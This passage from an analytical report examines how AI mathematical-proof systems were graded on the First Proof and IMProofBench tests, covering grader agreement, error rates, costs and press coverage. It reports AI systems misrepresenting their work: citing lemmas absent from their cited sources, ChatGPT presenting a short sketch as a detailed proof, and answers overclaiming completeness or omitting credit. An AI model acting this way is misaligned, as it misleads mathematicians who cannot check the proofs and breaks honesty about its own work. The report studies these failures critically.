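ProofCouncil ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the known cases p = 1/k. It also proved the inequality for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, a result the referees thought was new. Its main tool was a criterion about colourings that, after a trivial rescaling, is a case of the MMS conjecture. The referees judged the mathematics correct but asked for minor revisions because the answer never mentions the conjecture and is missing some citations.

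Recognising the conjecture would have led ProofCouncil to Pokrovskiy's theorem, and so to every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. It could also have led to some much larger values. Hartke and Stolee had proved the MMS bound, with a computer's help, for k from 4 to 7 whenever n is at least 3k + 2. Their result for 6 piles out of 20 settles p = 3/10, which neither ProofCouncil nor the human solution covers, and their result for 4 out of 14 settles p = 2/7. The bound was also known for k = 2 and n at least 8, and 2/6 is just 1/3, so the whole family 2/k follows from published results once someone makes the connection, although ProofCouncil's proof may still be new.

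The UCLA harness also ruled out the values above 1/3 correctly. It tried to prove the inequality for the remaining values using two lemmas. One compares an arbitrary division of the gold with equal boxes, and the other estimates the chance for equal boxes. Equal boxes are a natural case to focus on because all the examples that rule out larger values of p use them. The harness presented both lemmas as consequences of the literature, but neither seems to appear in the sources it cites, and it gave no valid derivation. The referees then found an explicit counterexample to the comparison lemma, so a better citation could not repair the proof.

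ChatGPT followed much the same plan, perhaps because the UCLA harness uses ChatGPT as its base model. ChatGPT's two lemmas are also missing from the sources it cites. The referees report no counterexample to its comparison lemma, but they noticed that even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of a conjecture by Endre Csóka, which was open and which they thought was probably at least as hard as the MMS conjecture. The rest of ChatGPT's argument appears correct but straightforward, so the lemmas contain nearly all the difficulty of the question.

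Momus proved the cases p = 1/k with the argument of Alon and colleagues, without crediting them. It then conjectured that the inequality holds only for these values and 0. ProofCouncil's proof for 2/9 disproves this, and so does the human solution, because most numbers below 10⁻⁴⁶ are not of the form 1/k.

### Why a partial answer passed

Someone who graded only the conclusions would probably have preferred the UCLA harness and ChatGPT to ProofCouncil, because those two tried to prove the whole range that Milojević and Sudakov expect to be correct, while ProofCouncil left most values undecided. But a mathematician who needs the inequality for p = 2/9 can take it from ProofCouncil's answer. The other two answers support it for that value only if the reader already accepts their lemmas.

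It is less obvious that ProofCouncil's answer should have passed. The question was which values of p the inequality holds for, and ProofCouncil settled only some of them. ProofCouncil also submitted an openly partial answer to Larry Guth's question, and the editors rejected it. One difference is that Guth had a complete proof to compare it with, whereas here the human solution was partial too. Compared with that solution, ProofCouncil did well. It proved the inequality for many values a person might use, although it missed nearly all of the tiny interval the human solution covers.

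First Proof's four grades have no category for a correct partial result, so the referees had to decide how much progress was enough. Correctness alone was evidently not enough, since Momus correctly proved the case p = 1/k and still received a failing grade. That proof repeated a known result, and Momus's answer also included a false conjecture, while ProofCouncil's answer contained something the referees considered new.

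The wording of the question may also have encouraged the systems to claim too much. It didn't indicate that the full answer was unknown or that proving a few cases might be enough, and ChatGPT's prompt included an instruction to keep working until it had a complete proof.

ProofCouncil's AI critic was stricter than the referees and rejected the answer at every stage. In their paper on the harness, Schmitt and colleagues list this as one of the critic's two notable failures. But the critic's job was to decide whether a proof was complete and correct, and an answer that leaves most values of p undecided is not complete. Schmitt and colleagues also report that ChatGPT, as an adviser, contributed useful ideas on this question, that Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a correct direction and that Gemini 3.1 Pro pointed to relevant analogies. The harness's computing agent, which also searched the literature,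 was especially active on this question. The submitted answer still missed the link to the MMS conjecture.

First Proof counts this question among the seven in the batch that at least one system passed, although neither the systems nor the people who posed it had fully solved it. If a pass required a full solution, the count would fall to six, the number of passing answers would fall from 17 to 16 out of 39, and the error rate would rise from 56% to 59%.

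### A proof five months later

In November 2026, Fan and Chen proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture*. They used ChatGPT to check their proofs and to help with a few special cases and calculations. They deduce from the result that the gold inequality holds for every p up to 1/4. Their theorem does not settle the question between 1/4 and 1/3, though the earlier results settle scattered values such as 2/7 and 3/10.

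The UCLA harness and ChatGPT were therefore right about every p up to 1/4, but their proofs still fail. The UCLA harness's comparison lemma is false, and ChatGPT's answer cites sources that don't contain the lemmas it needs.

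## How far judges agree, and errors found later

The referees agreed on all four answers to the coin question, but judges often disagree. One judge may miss an error that another finds, and missed errors make an AI system's error rate look too low. Two judges may notice the same sketchy passage but differ over how much detail a proof needs, which can make the rate look too low or too high. A judge who knows the field less well may reject a step because the result behind it is unfamiliar. This tends to make the rate look too high, because the judge fails a correct answer.

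### IMProofBench's repeated gradings

To test their grading, Schmitt and colleagues had several people independently grade answers to 18 questions, which gave 144 pairs of gradings to compare. The two graders gave the same score, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of the pairs and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. In the remaining 15 pairs they differed by at least two points, as when one grader sees minor progress and the other a complete solution.

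Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 if graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.40, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 27% of comparisons. The actual agreement rate was 40% of the way from 27% to 100%.

The effective sample is also smaller than 144, because the same grader can appear in several comparisons. If three people grade an answer and one is unusually strict, that person causes disagreement in two of the three comparisons.

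On the yes-or-no marks, graders' agreement ranged from 93.7% on whether the final result was correct to 66.7% on whether the answer contained incorrect logic.

Even the middling figures may overstate how well the graders agree, because two people will often agree by chance about anything rare. The graders agreed 74.4% of the time on whether an answer contained hallucinated facts. Two graders who each marked a random 15% of answers as hallucinated would agree on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, of them. The true share in the regraded sample may have been higher than 15%, which would make the agreement more impressive, but the raw percentage doesn't show whether it was. The error types that IMProofBench reports for each model are therefore weaker evidence than its scores.

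Schmitt and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and found that the second grader sometimes marked a correct solution wrong because the grader did not know that a result cited by the model exists and applies. They expect this to happen much less with the official graders, who wrote the questions. That is plausible, but testing it would require two graders who know a question equally well.

### The effect on a success rate

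Suppose an AI system gives complete proofs for a share s of the questions. Suppose also that graders wrongly fail a share b of the complete proofs and wrongly pass a share a of the incomplete ones. The reported success rate is then

s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a.

If graders accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, a system with a true success rate of 50% still scores 50%, because the mistakes cancel out. But a system with a true rate of 10% scores 18%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 82%, so random grading mistakes make weak and strong systems look more alike than they are.

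Grading mistakes that all go in one direction don't cancel out, so they skew the measured success rate. GPT-5.4's estimated success rate on IMProofBench is 49%. If graders failed a fifth of the complete proofs and made no other mistakes, the true rate would be about 61%. If they instead passed a tenth of the incomplete proofs, it would be about 43%.

The repeated gradings don't show which of these is closer to the truth. Schmitt and colleagues don't report how often two graders disagreed about whether a proof was complete, and the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 44%. Agreement would not prove that the graders were right, either, because two graders can miss the same error. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, cites an argument by Löwe that agreement between referees cannot show whether they judge correctness reliably.

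Schmitt and colleagues also recalculated the results using random selections of the questions and found standard errors of about 7 percentage points for the five leading models. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49% to 46%, is well within that margin. Because each question's author grades the answers to it, the standard errors reflect some of the variation in strictness between graders, but not any leniency they all share.

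### First Proof's first batch

On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues published their first ten questions and put encrypted solutions online. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system until the organisers released the solutions late on 13 February. The organisers had no formal grading scheme and hoped to learn, among other things, how to grade the answers. Mathematicians discussed the attempts on a public message board.

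In trials the organisers had run themselves, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think solved two of the ten questions, according to Kolda in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. One was Kolda's own, about solving a large system of equations efficiently. The best AI answer needed less computation than Kolda's solution, but the AI answer cited no source for its main idea. Kolda became suspicious because two AI systems had given such similar answers, and then found the idea in an existing paper.

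Martin Hairer's question had a similar problem. A very short sketch of the proof had been on his website for some time, and ChatGPT simply quoted it, claiming that it contained a detailed proof.

Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that experts began to question credible-looking outside solutions almost as soon as the organisers released their own, and that checking them properly would take days.

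On 14 February, OpenAI posted an unreleased model's attempts at all ten questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company believed six had "a high chance of being correct". OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, reduced this to at least five (questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), with several others still under review. OpenAI had at first thought its answer to question 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

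OpenAI didn't explain in its statement what was wrong with that answer. Paul Nelson, who contributed question 2, described a mistake that models made during the organisers' trials. The question asks whether a single function works for every member of a family of mathematical objects, but some answers chose a different function for each member. This is like being asked for one key that opens every door in a building and handing over a separate key for each door. The easier version has a well-known solution, so an answer to it can look sound to someone who has lost track of the question.

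### How much did people help?

Under the organisers' rules, an AI system should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of the problem. OpenAI acknowledged "limited human supervision". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, and they asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented on them. They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some questions, a person chose the best of several attempts.

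Suggesting a strategy seems to conflict with the rules, since choosing one is often a large part of solving a problem. It is less clear whether asking for clarification does. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, point out that human referees routinely ask authors for clarification, so a proof might still count as the machine's own work if the questions contain no mathematical ideas. But they add that with problems this hard, it takes an expert to know which step to ask about.

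Feng and colleagues work at or with Google DeepMind, and their system, Aletheia, is built on the model Gemini 3 Deep Think. They took a stricter approach than OpenAI, in that they pasted in the questions unchanged and nobody communicated with the system while it worked or edited the mathematics afterwards. People chose between the answers of two versions of Aletheia, which the rules did not seem to forbid, but Feng and colleagues admit that this kind of selection can be a huge advantage.

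### Seven opinions on one proof

Both versions of Aletheia attempted six of the questions and gave no solution to the other four. Feng and colleagues asked at least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, to assess the answers to each question. They counted an answer as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions.

By majority opinion, Aletheia solved all six questions (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), counting the better of its two answers to each. Of the twelve answers, experts clearly accepted eight and were divided over one, and the other three failed. One of those three relied on an outdated meaning of a technical term, so the reviewers didn't check its mathematics.

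Another failed answer, to question 7, contains an error that a reader can easily miss. It relied on the claim that if a space has a symmetry that swaps its points in pairs and leaves none fixed, then a number called the Euler characteristic must be even. This is true for a space built from finitely many pieces, because the pieces also pair off, but the argument fails when there are infinitely many pieces, even if the Euler characteristic is finite. Shmuel Weinberger, who contributed the question, had noted the same fallacy in other AI attempts.

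The divided opinions were about question 8, Mohammed Abouzaid's question on smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. Before the deadline, three outside specialists in symplectic geometry, the question's field, judged Aletheia's answer correct. A mathematician inside Google had reservations, so Feng and colleagues asked for more opinions. They ended up with seven, from four specialists and three mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Five considered the proof correct, while one specialist and one of the others considered it incomplete.

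None of the seven experts claimed to have found an error, including the two who didn't accept the proof. Most of the seven, including some who accepted it, thought that two of its steps were vague or sketchy. The weakest point was where the smoothing near each corner has to extend along the edges. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts essentially agreed on the mathematics and differed over what "publishable after minor revisions" means. Expertise doesn't explain the split, since both groups were divided.

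Abouzaid and colleagues include Abouzaid's comments on other models' answers that went wrong at about the same point. The errors in those answers could be repaired, but only with significant calculations. If the same is true of Aletheia's answer, the two experts who doubted it were applying a reasonable standard.

The two companies' lists have only questions 5, 9 and 10 in common. Together they cover eight of the ten questions, all except 1 and 3. Moskowitz, writing in June, gives a more cautious total of at least six. The answers had no common graders, so there was no authoritative count.

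### What the organisers changed

The organisers introduced controlled runs and formal grading for the second batch in response to these problems. They also registered a nonprofit foundation to oversee the work and cut the time allowed from a week to 24 hours. Abouzaid and colleagues moved open participation to a separate, informal experiment with fewer questions, and asked all participants for a complete transcript and a record of the computing used.

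The new rules made the results much easier to trust, but they excluded the companies' internal models. According to Scientific American, the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models in February.

The test of whether anyone would need to review a fix also gave referees a clearer definition of "minor revisions", a phrase Aletheia's judges had disagreed about. Referees still have to use their judgement, because they can differ in how confident they are, but they are all answering the same question. According to Scientific American, some answers still fell on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold".

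### The dispute over the matroid answer

The hardest case in the second batch was ProofCouncil's answer to the matroid question, which the organisers labelled 8A. Its proof gives no support for the "fact" that a certain equation describes a nested sequence of valuated matroids, which are matroids with numerical weights attached.

The referees agreed that the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether the answer deserved major revisions or rejection.

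First Proof's definitions don't settle this. ProofCouncil had a workable strategy with a large piece missing if the claim is true, but the strategy fails if it is false. The right grade therefore depended on a mathematical question that none of the referees could answer.

Two of the three preferred major revisions, but the editors chose rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues describe a major gap that it was "unclear a priori how to fill". That fits the wording of the lowest grade, which applies when a strategy is not clearly salvageable, even if it probably is.

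ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer on von Neumann algebras had a similar gap, and one referee placed it between major revisions and rejection. The final verdict was major revisions. The main difference between the two cases was that this referee knew the approach works and the gap could be filled.

The dispute did not affect ProofCouncil's number of passes, since both grades are failures. If major revisions counted as a success, changing the verdict would reduce the batch's error rate from 49% to 46%.

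### From separate reports to one verdict

It was sensible to let referees ask one another for mathematical clarification but not for a verdict. Suppose a referee can't see why one line follows from another, and a colleague points to a formula in a textbook. The referee can look up the formula and check the step, so the judgement is still the referee's own. If the colleague instead says that the answer ought to pass, that opinion is much harder to check, and the two referees' reports may reflect only one judgement.

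Independent grading matters most for missed errors. If three referees each have a 20% chance of missing an error, and those chances are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they discuss the proof and two defer to the third, the figure could be close to 20%. But discussion also lets a referee who has found an error show it to the others. A test could get both benefits by recording each referee's grade before any discussion and again afterwards.

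The debate over 8A suggests that some of the June conversations went beyond clarification. Agreement among First Proof's referees is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if they had worked alone. Still, the organisers' summaries describe no disagreement over whether an answer should pass, only over which of the two passing grades or two failing grades it should get.

The editors read the reports and chose a single grade for each answer, and no simple rule reproduces their choices. They overruled the majority on 8A and on ChatGPT's topology answer. In the topology case they followed the most lenient referee, but when the two referees of ProofCouncil's computability answer split between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions", the editors chose "minor revisions".

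That last disagreement was also about standards. The referee who asked for minor revisions called the solution correct and had "essentially only expository concerns". First Proof defines an answer with only stylistic problems as essentially flawless, so the two referees may have had the same opinion of the proof but labelled it differently.

The editors can use their discretion to correct for such differences, and they published their reasoning along with the reports. But other editors might reach different verdicts from the same reports. In the second batch, this would mainly affect how many answers were rated flawless, because the known disagreements were not about whether an answer passed.

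### How often refereed mathematics turns out to be wrong

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recounts that when the Royal Society in London began to commission written reports in the 1830s, its first two referees disagreed. It also cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's opinion that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed, and Joseph Grcar's finding that published mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields, although its journals publish very few corrections.

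There are few numerical estimates. The computer scientist Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, estimates that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem. Lamport had previously said in talks that a third contain incorrect theorems, and published the correction because that is a much stronger claim, since a true theorem can have a faulty proof.

The estimate comes from reviews that one mathematician, George Bergman, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which describes and assesses published papers. All the papers were in Bergman's area of algebra. Lamport had to decide from each review whether a mistake was a real error or a typo, which depends on what the paper's author believed. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, with consistent results, but another person might classify the reviews differently. A third is a rough figure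 for one field, and it could be far off for mathematics as a whole.

Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an AI system to search for errors in more than 65,000 papers from a preprint server, where many papers appear before peer review. The share of papers with detected errors ranged from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview, where the system flagged seven papers by Euler. These rates depend on how many errors the system missed and how many it reported falsely, so they are no more reliable than Lamport's.

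The best evidence about a leading journal concerns theorem statements, which are easier to check than proofs. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated statements from 50 papers into Lean, had AI models look for mistakes, and reviewed the reported mistakes by hand. Seven of the 50 papers left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. The search also found mistakes in 11 of the researchers' translations, even though people had already reviewed them.

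Seven out of 50 is 14%, but most of those papers would need only minor revisions under First Proof's rules, because a specialist can usually add a trivial assumption without anyone reviewing the change. Errors that people find in their own published work can be similarly harmless. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, Aaronson recalls admitting to four substantive mathematical errors in earlier papers, none of which affected the papers' main messages.

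Other errors are serious and stay hidden for years. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, discovered long after publication that a key lemma in an important paper was wrong. According to the history of refereeing, his explanation was that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. But refereeing can also work very well. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap that took a year to repair.

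These figures are not directly comparable with the 56% error rate in First Proof's second batch, because published papers have already been through some selection and correction, whereas the AI systems had one attempt. A fairer comparison would have referees grade AI answers and first drafts by human mathematicians without knowing which were which. First Proof did not grade its human solutions on the same scale as the AI answers.

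The human record is more useful as a warning that some of the answers that passed may be wrong. First Proof's referees had some advantages over journal referees, because the answers were short, each had at least two readers, and there was no trusted author to defer to. But they did in two days what Scientific American says usually takes half a year or more. If two of the 17 passing answers contain an unnoticed serious error, the true error rate is 62%.

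## Error rates when the judges already had a solution

First Proof's referees and most of IMProofBench's graders had a human solution to compare each answer with. The verdicts for the second batch are the ones Abouzaid and colleagues published in June. The scores for the third batch come from First Proof's October announcement and from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, which lists all five systems.

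| Date | System | Answers graded | Correct | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | Minor revisions or better | $3,186 |
| June 2026 | UCLA harness | 10 | 5 | Minor revisions or better | $4,799 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | Minor revisions or better | $117 |
| June 2026 | Momus | 10 | 1 | Minor revisions or better | $1,014 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | Average score of at least 0.5 | $1,888 |
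| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | Average score of at least 0.5 | $36 |
| October 2026 | MerLean | 10 | 4 | Average score of at least 0.5 | not announced |
| October 2026 | Siege | 5 | 3 | Average score of at least 0.5 | not announced |
| October 2026 | Humanize | 10 | 0 | Average score of at least 0.5 | about $2,000 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (IMProofBench proofs) | 39 | 49% of 62, estimated | Complete solution | not given |
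| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (IMProofBench proofs) | 48 | 46% of 62, estimated | Complete solution | not given |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (IMProofBench final answers) | 40 | 75% | Match with a key | not given |

The editors passed 17 of the 39 answers from the four systems in the second batch, asked for major revisions to 3 and rejected 19. ProofCouncil's answer to the lattice question is missing, but First Proof's October comparison appears to count it as a seventh pass.

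The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five questions and failed the same five. ProofCouncil passed four of the five they passed, along with the questions on coin tosses and the heat equation, which no other system passed. Momus passed only the topology question, which the other three systems also passed.

In the third batch, ProofCouncil failed only one question, about geodesic boundaries, on which GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.67. Astra failed three questions that ProofCouncil solved. MerLean, whose harness calls Astra and another OpenAI model, solved three fewer questions than Astra did alone, so a harness does not always improve a model's results.

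Each of the ten questions in the third batch was solved by at least one system, compared with seven of the ten in the second. The systems would be less useful in practice than this suggests, because a mathematician with five answers to one question would still have to work out which is right.

### How IMProofBench estimates missing grades

GPT-5.4 has 39 graded proofs on IMProofBench, but its 49% refers to 62 questions. Schmitt and colleagues estimate the rest with a partial credit model, a statistical method in which each AI model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. Each AI model also has three thresholds, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, for the steps from no progress to minor, major and full progress. The chance of a score of k is proportional to

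exp[(θ − b − τ₁) + … + (θ − b − τₖ)],

and for a score of 0 this expression is simply 1. The separate thresholds allow for an AI model that often makes major progress but seldom finishes.

Suppose all three thresholds are 0 and the ability exceeds the difficulty by 1. The four scores then have weights 1, e, e² and e³, or about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which gives a 64% chance of a complete solution. If the question is harder by 2, the weights decrease as the score rises, and the chance falls to 3%. An ungraded answer therefore adds 0.64 of a complete solution to the total in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

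Estimating the missing grades is better than taking the percentage among the graded answers, which would overstate the score of a model whose graders happened to finish the easy questions first. But at least 23 of GPT-5.4's 62 results are estimates, and the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in both algebraic geometry and bioinformatics. The estimates could also be wrong if graders tended to put off the longest and most confusing answers.

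The 49% also covers a mixture of questions. The full collection has 77 questions, and the paper describes 23 of them as open, so the graders had no solution to compare those answers with. If the 62 questions include the same share of open ones and GPT-5.4 solved none of those, its success rate on the others would be about 70%. That is a guess at an upper limit, but it shows why comparing the 49% with First Proof's percentages can't establish which test is harder.

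GPT-5.4 made some progress on all but 9% of the questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave complete solutions to an estimated 32%. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, the main models in First Proof's third batch, are newer than these three.

### What ten questions can show

GPT-6 Astra solved seven questions out of ten. Suppose it would solve a share p of all questions like these. On ten questions drawn at random, the share it solves would fall within

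1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

of p about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, contains every p for which the observed share lies within that distance. If p were 0.40, the distance would be 0.30, so a result of 0.7 is just within reach. If p were 0.89, the distance would be 0.19, and 0.7 is again just within reach. Astra's result is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

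ProofCouncil got nine out of ten questions right, which gives an interval of 60% to 98% for its true success rate, or 2% to 40% for its true error rate. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each got five out of ten in June, so their true success rates could be from 24% to 76%. IMProofBench has more questions, and its standard error of 7 points gives a range of about 35% to 63% for GPT-5.4's true success rate.

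These ranges account only for chance in which questions came up, not for grading mistakes. Because the organisers picked the questions by hand, the ranges don't apply to mathematics in general.

The 39 answers in the second batch are not independent trials, because the four systems answered the same ten questions and three of them relied mainly on the same model. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT passed and failed the same questions, so grading the second of them added almost no information about how hard the questions were. Pooling the answers as if they were independent would put the overall success rate between 29% and 59%, a narrower range than the data justify.

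Two systems that answer the same questions are easier to compare, because only the questions where their results differ matter. ProofCouncil and Astra differed on four questions in the third batch, and ProofCouncil did better on three. If both systems were equally likely to do better on each of the four, the chance of either system doing better on at least three would be 5 in 8. ProofCouncil may well be better than Astra, but these scores are only weak evidence of that.

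Humanize's zero is more informative because its interval, 0% to 28%, lies entirely below those of Astra and ProofCouncil. First Proof concluded that open-weight models trail closed ones by much more in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months in May. The reviewers thought Humanize was generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model in December 2025.

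There is clearly a gap between these particular systems, but how many months it represents is much less certain. The estimate is based on one open-weight entrant, which used its own harness and had no web search, and on the reviewers' impressions of an older model that did not take the test. MerLean's result shows how much a harness can affect performance, so Kimi K3 may be only partly responsible for Humanize's failure. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027 to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

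### Errors per question and errors per answer

Siege answered five of the ten questions in the third batch and got three right. Its error rate is 40% per submitted answer (2 of 5), but 70% per question (7 of 10) if unanswered questions count as errors. The other systems answered all ten questions, so each has a single error rate: 10% for ProofCouncil, 30% for Astra, 60% for MerLean and 100% for Humanize.

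A mathematician deciding whether to consult a system needs the error rate per question, which is how often they will fail to get a correct proof. Someone who already has an answer from the system needs the error rate per submitted answer. Siege has a higher error rate than MerLean per question but a lower one per submitted answer. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, Siege would have scored 1 and MerLean −2. The official totals may differ because the referees' averages included values in between.

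A system that attempts one easy question and gets it right has an error rate of zero, so error rates per answer have to be reported with the number of answers. Siege gave only five answers and got three right, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 88%, so its advantage over MerLean could easily be luck.

It is also unclear whether the answers Siege withheld were wrong. One of the questions it declined was the one on geodesic boundaries, which ProofCouncil also failed to solve. But the referees could not grade what Siege didn't submit, so nobody knows how many correct proofs it withheld.

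An answer that admits to being partial is partly like an abstention, because it warns the reader not to rely on it. Failures without such a warning do the most harm to readers who cannot check the mathematics. In their summaries of the second batch, the referees mention such an admission in one failed answer from ProofCouncil and one from the UCLA harness. Excluding those two, 2 of ProofCouncil's 8 answers failed, as did 4 of the UCLA harness's 9 and 5 of ChatGPT's 10. The referees may not have recorded every admission, so the true counts of failures without a warning could be lower.

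### Why June and October do not make a trend

From June to October, ProofCouncil's score rose from six to nine and OpenAI's from five to seven. OpenAI's rise could be due to chance, since a 95% interval for the change in its success rate runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 53.

The questions also changed. The page limit for the human proof rose from 8 to 12, which may have let in harder questions. If so, the scores understate the improvement. But the length of a proof is a poor guide to how hard it is to find, and the change of grading scale could have raised or lowered the scores.

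How close a question is to published work may matter more than its length. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the three unsolved questions in the second batch tended to be further from the existing literature, in their subject or in the ideas of the proof, but that it was unclear whether they were harder than the rest. Johannes Schmitt's team found that on some of these three questions the systems seemed to lack one more unexpected idea, and on others they had the right approach but couldn't carry out the details. A later batch with two more questions close to the literature could raise every system's score even if no system had improved.

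Any overall error rate depends heavily on which systems entered. The rate across all submitted answers fell from 56% in June to 49% in October, but Momus's faulty run raised the June figure and Humanize's ten failures raised the October one. Without those two systems, the rate fell from 45% to 34%.

No system ran unchanged in both batches. Running an old one on the new questions would be a fairly easy way to tell whether the systems improved or the questions were easier. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was public by May, so it cannot have been trained on the solutions First Proof released in October, and it could still be tested on the third batch with web search off. If it solved about five questions again, the rise to seven would look more like real improvement. If it solved seven, the October questions were probably easier for these models.

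IMProofBench comes closer to this design because it compares models on the same questions. This makes its rise from 32% for GPT-5.2 to 49% for GPT-5.4 easier to interpret than First Proof's. However, the token-counting bug cut short more runs for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.4, which may account for part of the difference.

### What the answers cost

The costs in the table are for using the AI models. Renting the computers that ran the second batch added less than $35 for all four systems together. Momus's logs recorded only token counts, so Abouzaid and colleagues worked out its cost from Google's list prices.

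The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five questions, but the harness cost $4,799 and ChatGPT cost $117. ProofCouncil passed six. Four of them cost between $36 and $86 each, and the two that only ProofCouncil solved, on the heat equation and the coin tosses, cost $313 and $712.

Failures were expensive, because a harness that keeps checking and revising runs up charges even when it is stuck. About 61% of ProofCouncil's total cost went to the three answers that failed, including $951 for Larry Guth's question. Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Scientific American about charges of almost $1,000 for a wrong answer. But persistence sometimes helped. Abouzaid also described an AI system that carried through a strategy the question's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

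The amount of text a system generated did not predict how many questions it passed. Momus produced 78 million tokens, about four times as many as either ProofCouncil or the UCLA harness, and passed one question. ChatGPT produced fewer than half a million and passed five.

By October, both returning teams were solving more questions for less money. OpenAI's cost fell from $117 to $36, and ProofCouncil's fell from $3,186 to $1,888. ProofCouncil still spent $1,852 more than Astra for a net gain of two correct answers, or $926 each. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

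These figures exclude the experts' time, which changes the comparison. Thirty reviewers met for two days in October to grade 45 answers, or about one and a third working days per answer. Assuming, for illustration, that a day of an expert's time is worth $500, checking each answer cost about $670. With checking included, Astra's ten answers cost roughly $6,700 and ProofCouncil's $8,550, or about $960 per correct answer for Astra and $950 for ProofCouncil. A harness that costs fifty times as much to run can therefore cost about the same per correct answer if it saves experts from reading wrong proofs.

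### How the press described the results

In June, Castelvecchi's article in Nature ran under the headline "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test", and Husain told readers of Gulf News that AI had failed to match top mathematicians (*AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*). In October, by contrast, Antipov (2026) used a headline in the Russian trade press to congratulate readers because AI had almost caught up with mathematicians, and to warn them to get their wallets ready (*Поздравляем, ИИ почти догнал математиков. Готовьте кошельки, бесплатный ум закончился*).

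First Proof made no such comparison in either batch. It chose questions that their authors had already solved, at least in part, so the human side was bound to do well. These authors were specialists who had spent between a few hours and several months on their own questions. Nobody gave one mathematician all ten questions and 24 hours, and most would probably have solved very few because the questions came from ten different fields.

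Antipov also writes that a researcher with a large budget can get noticeably more out of the same base model. ProofCouncil's nine against Astra's seven doesn't quite support that, because some of ProofCouncil's advantage may come from other models. According to First Proof's list of entrants, it also used GPT-6 Astra Pro, two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Castelvecchi placed the UCLA harness second in June and OpenAI's ChatGPT third, although both had passed the same five questions. The published verdicts include no reason for that order. If anything, ChatGPT did better in them, with two essentially flawless answers to the UCLA harness's one.

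Scientific American gave ranges to allow for borderline answers, with "four to five" correct for ChatGPT and six or seven for ProofCouncil. The editors' final counts were five and six. The ranges show doubts about the grading that single scores would hide, but they don't account for chance in which ten questions came up. A different ten could have moved either score by two or three.

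## Error rates on open questions

An open question is one that nobody is known to have answered. A judge grading an answer to one has no human solution from which to learn where the difficulty lies, or even whether the conclusion is true. The judge must also check whether the question was really open and whether its wording matches what its author meant. When a company announces results, outsiders usually see only the answers it chose to publish.

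### Is the question open and correctly stated?

Paul Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganised sources. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write that mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that had already been solved. An "open" listing in Thomas Bloom's database roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

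Other lists have similar faults. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a group theory problem because the answer was already in the literature. It also rejected Vaught's conjecture, a well-known problem in logic, because of how its source worded it. In that wording, the number of different countable structures that satisfy a given set of axioms cannot lie strictly between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that there are no sizes between those two, so if it is assumed, the conjecture follows immediately.

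A missing condition can make a hard problem trivial. For example, people often shorten Goldbach's conjecture to "every even number is the sum of two primes". The number 2 is a counterexample to that sentence, since the smallest sum of two primes is 4, but it doesn't refute the actual conjecture, which covers only even numbers greater than 2.

### 700 problems from Erdős's list

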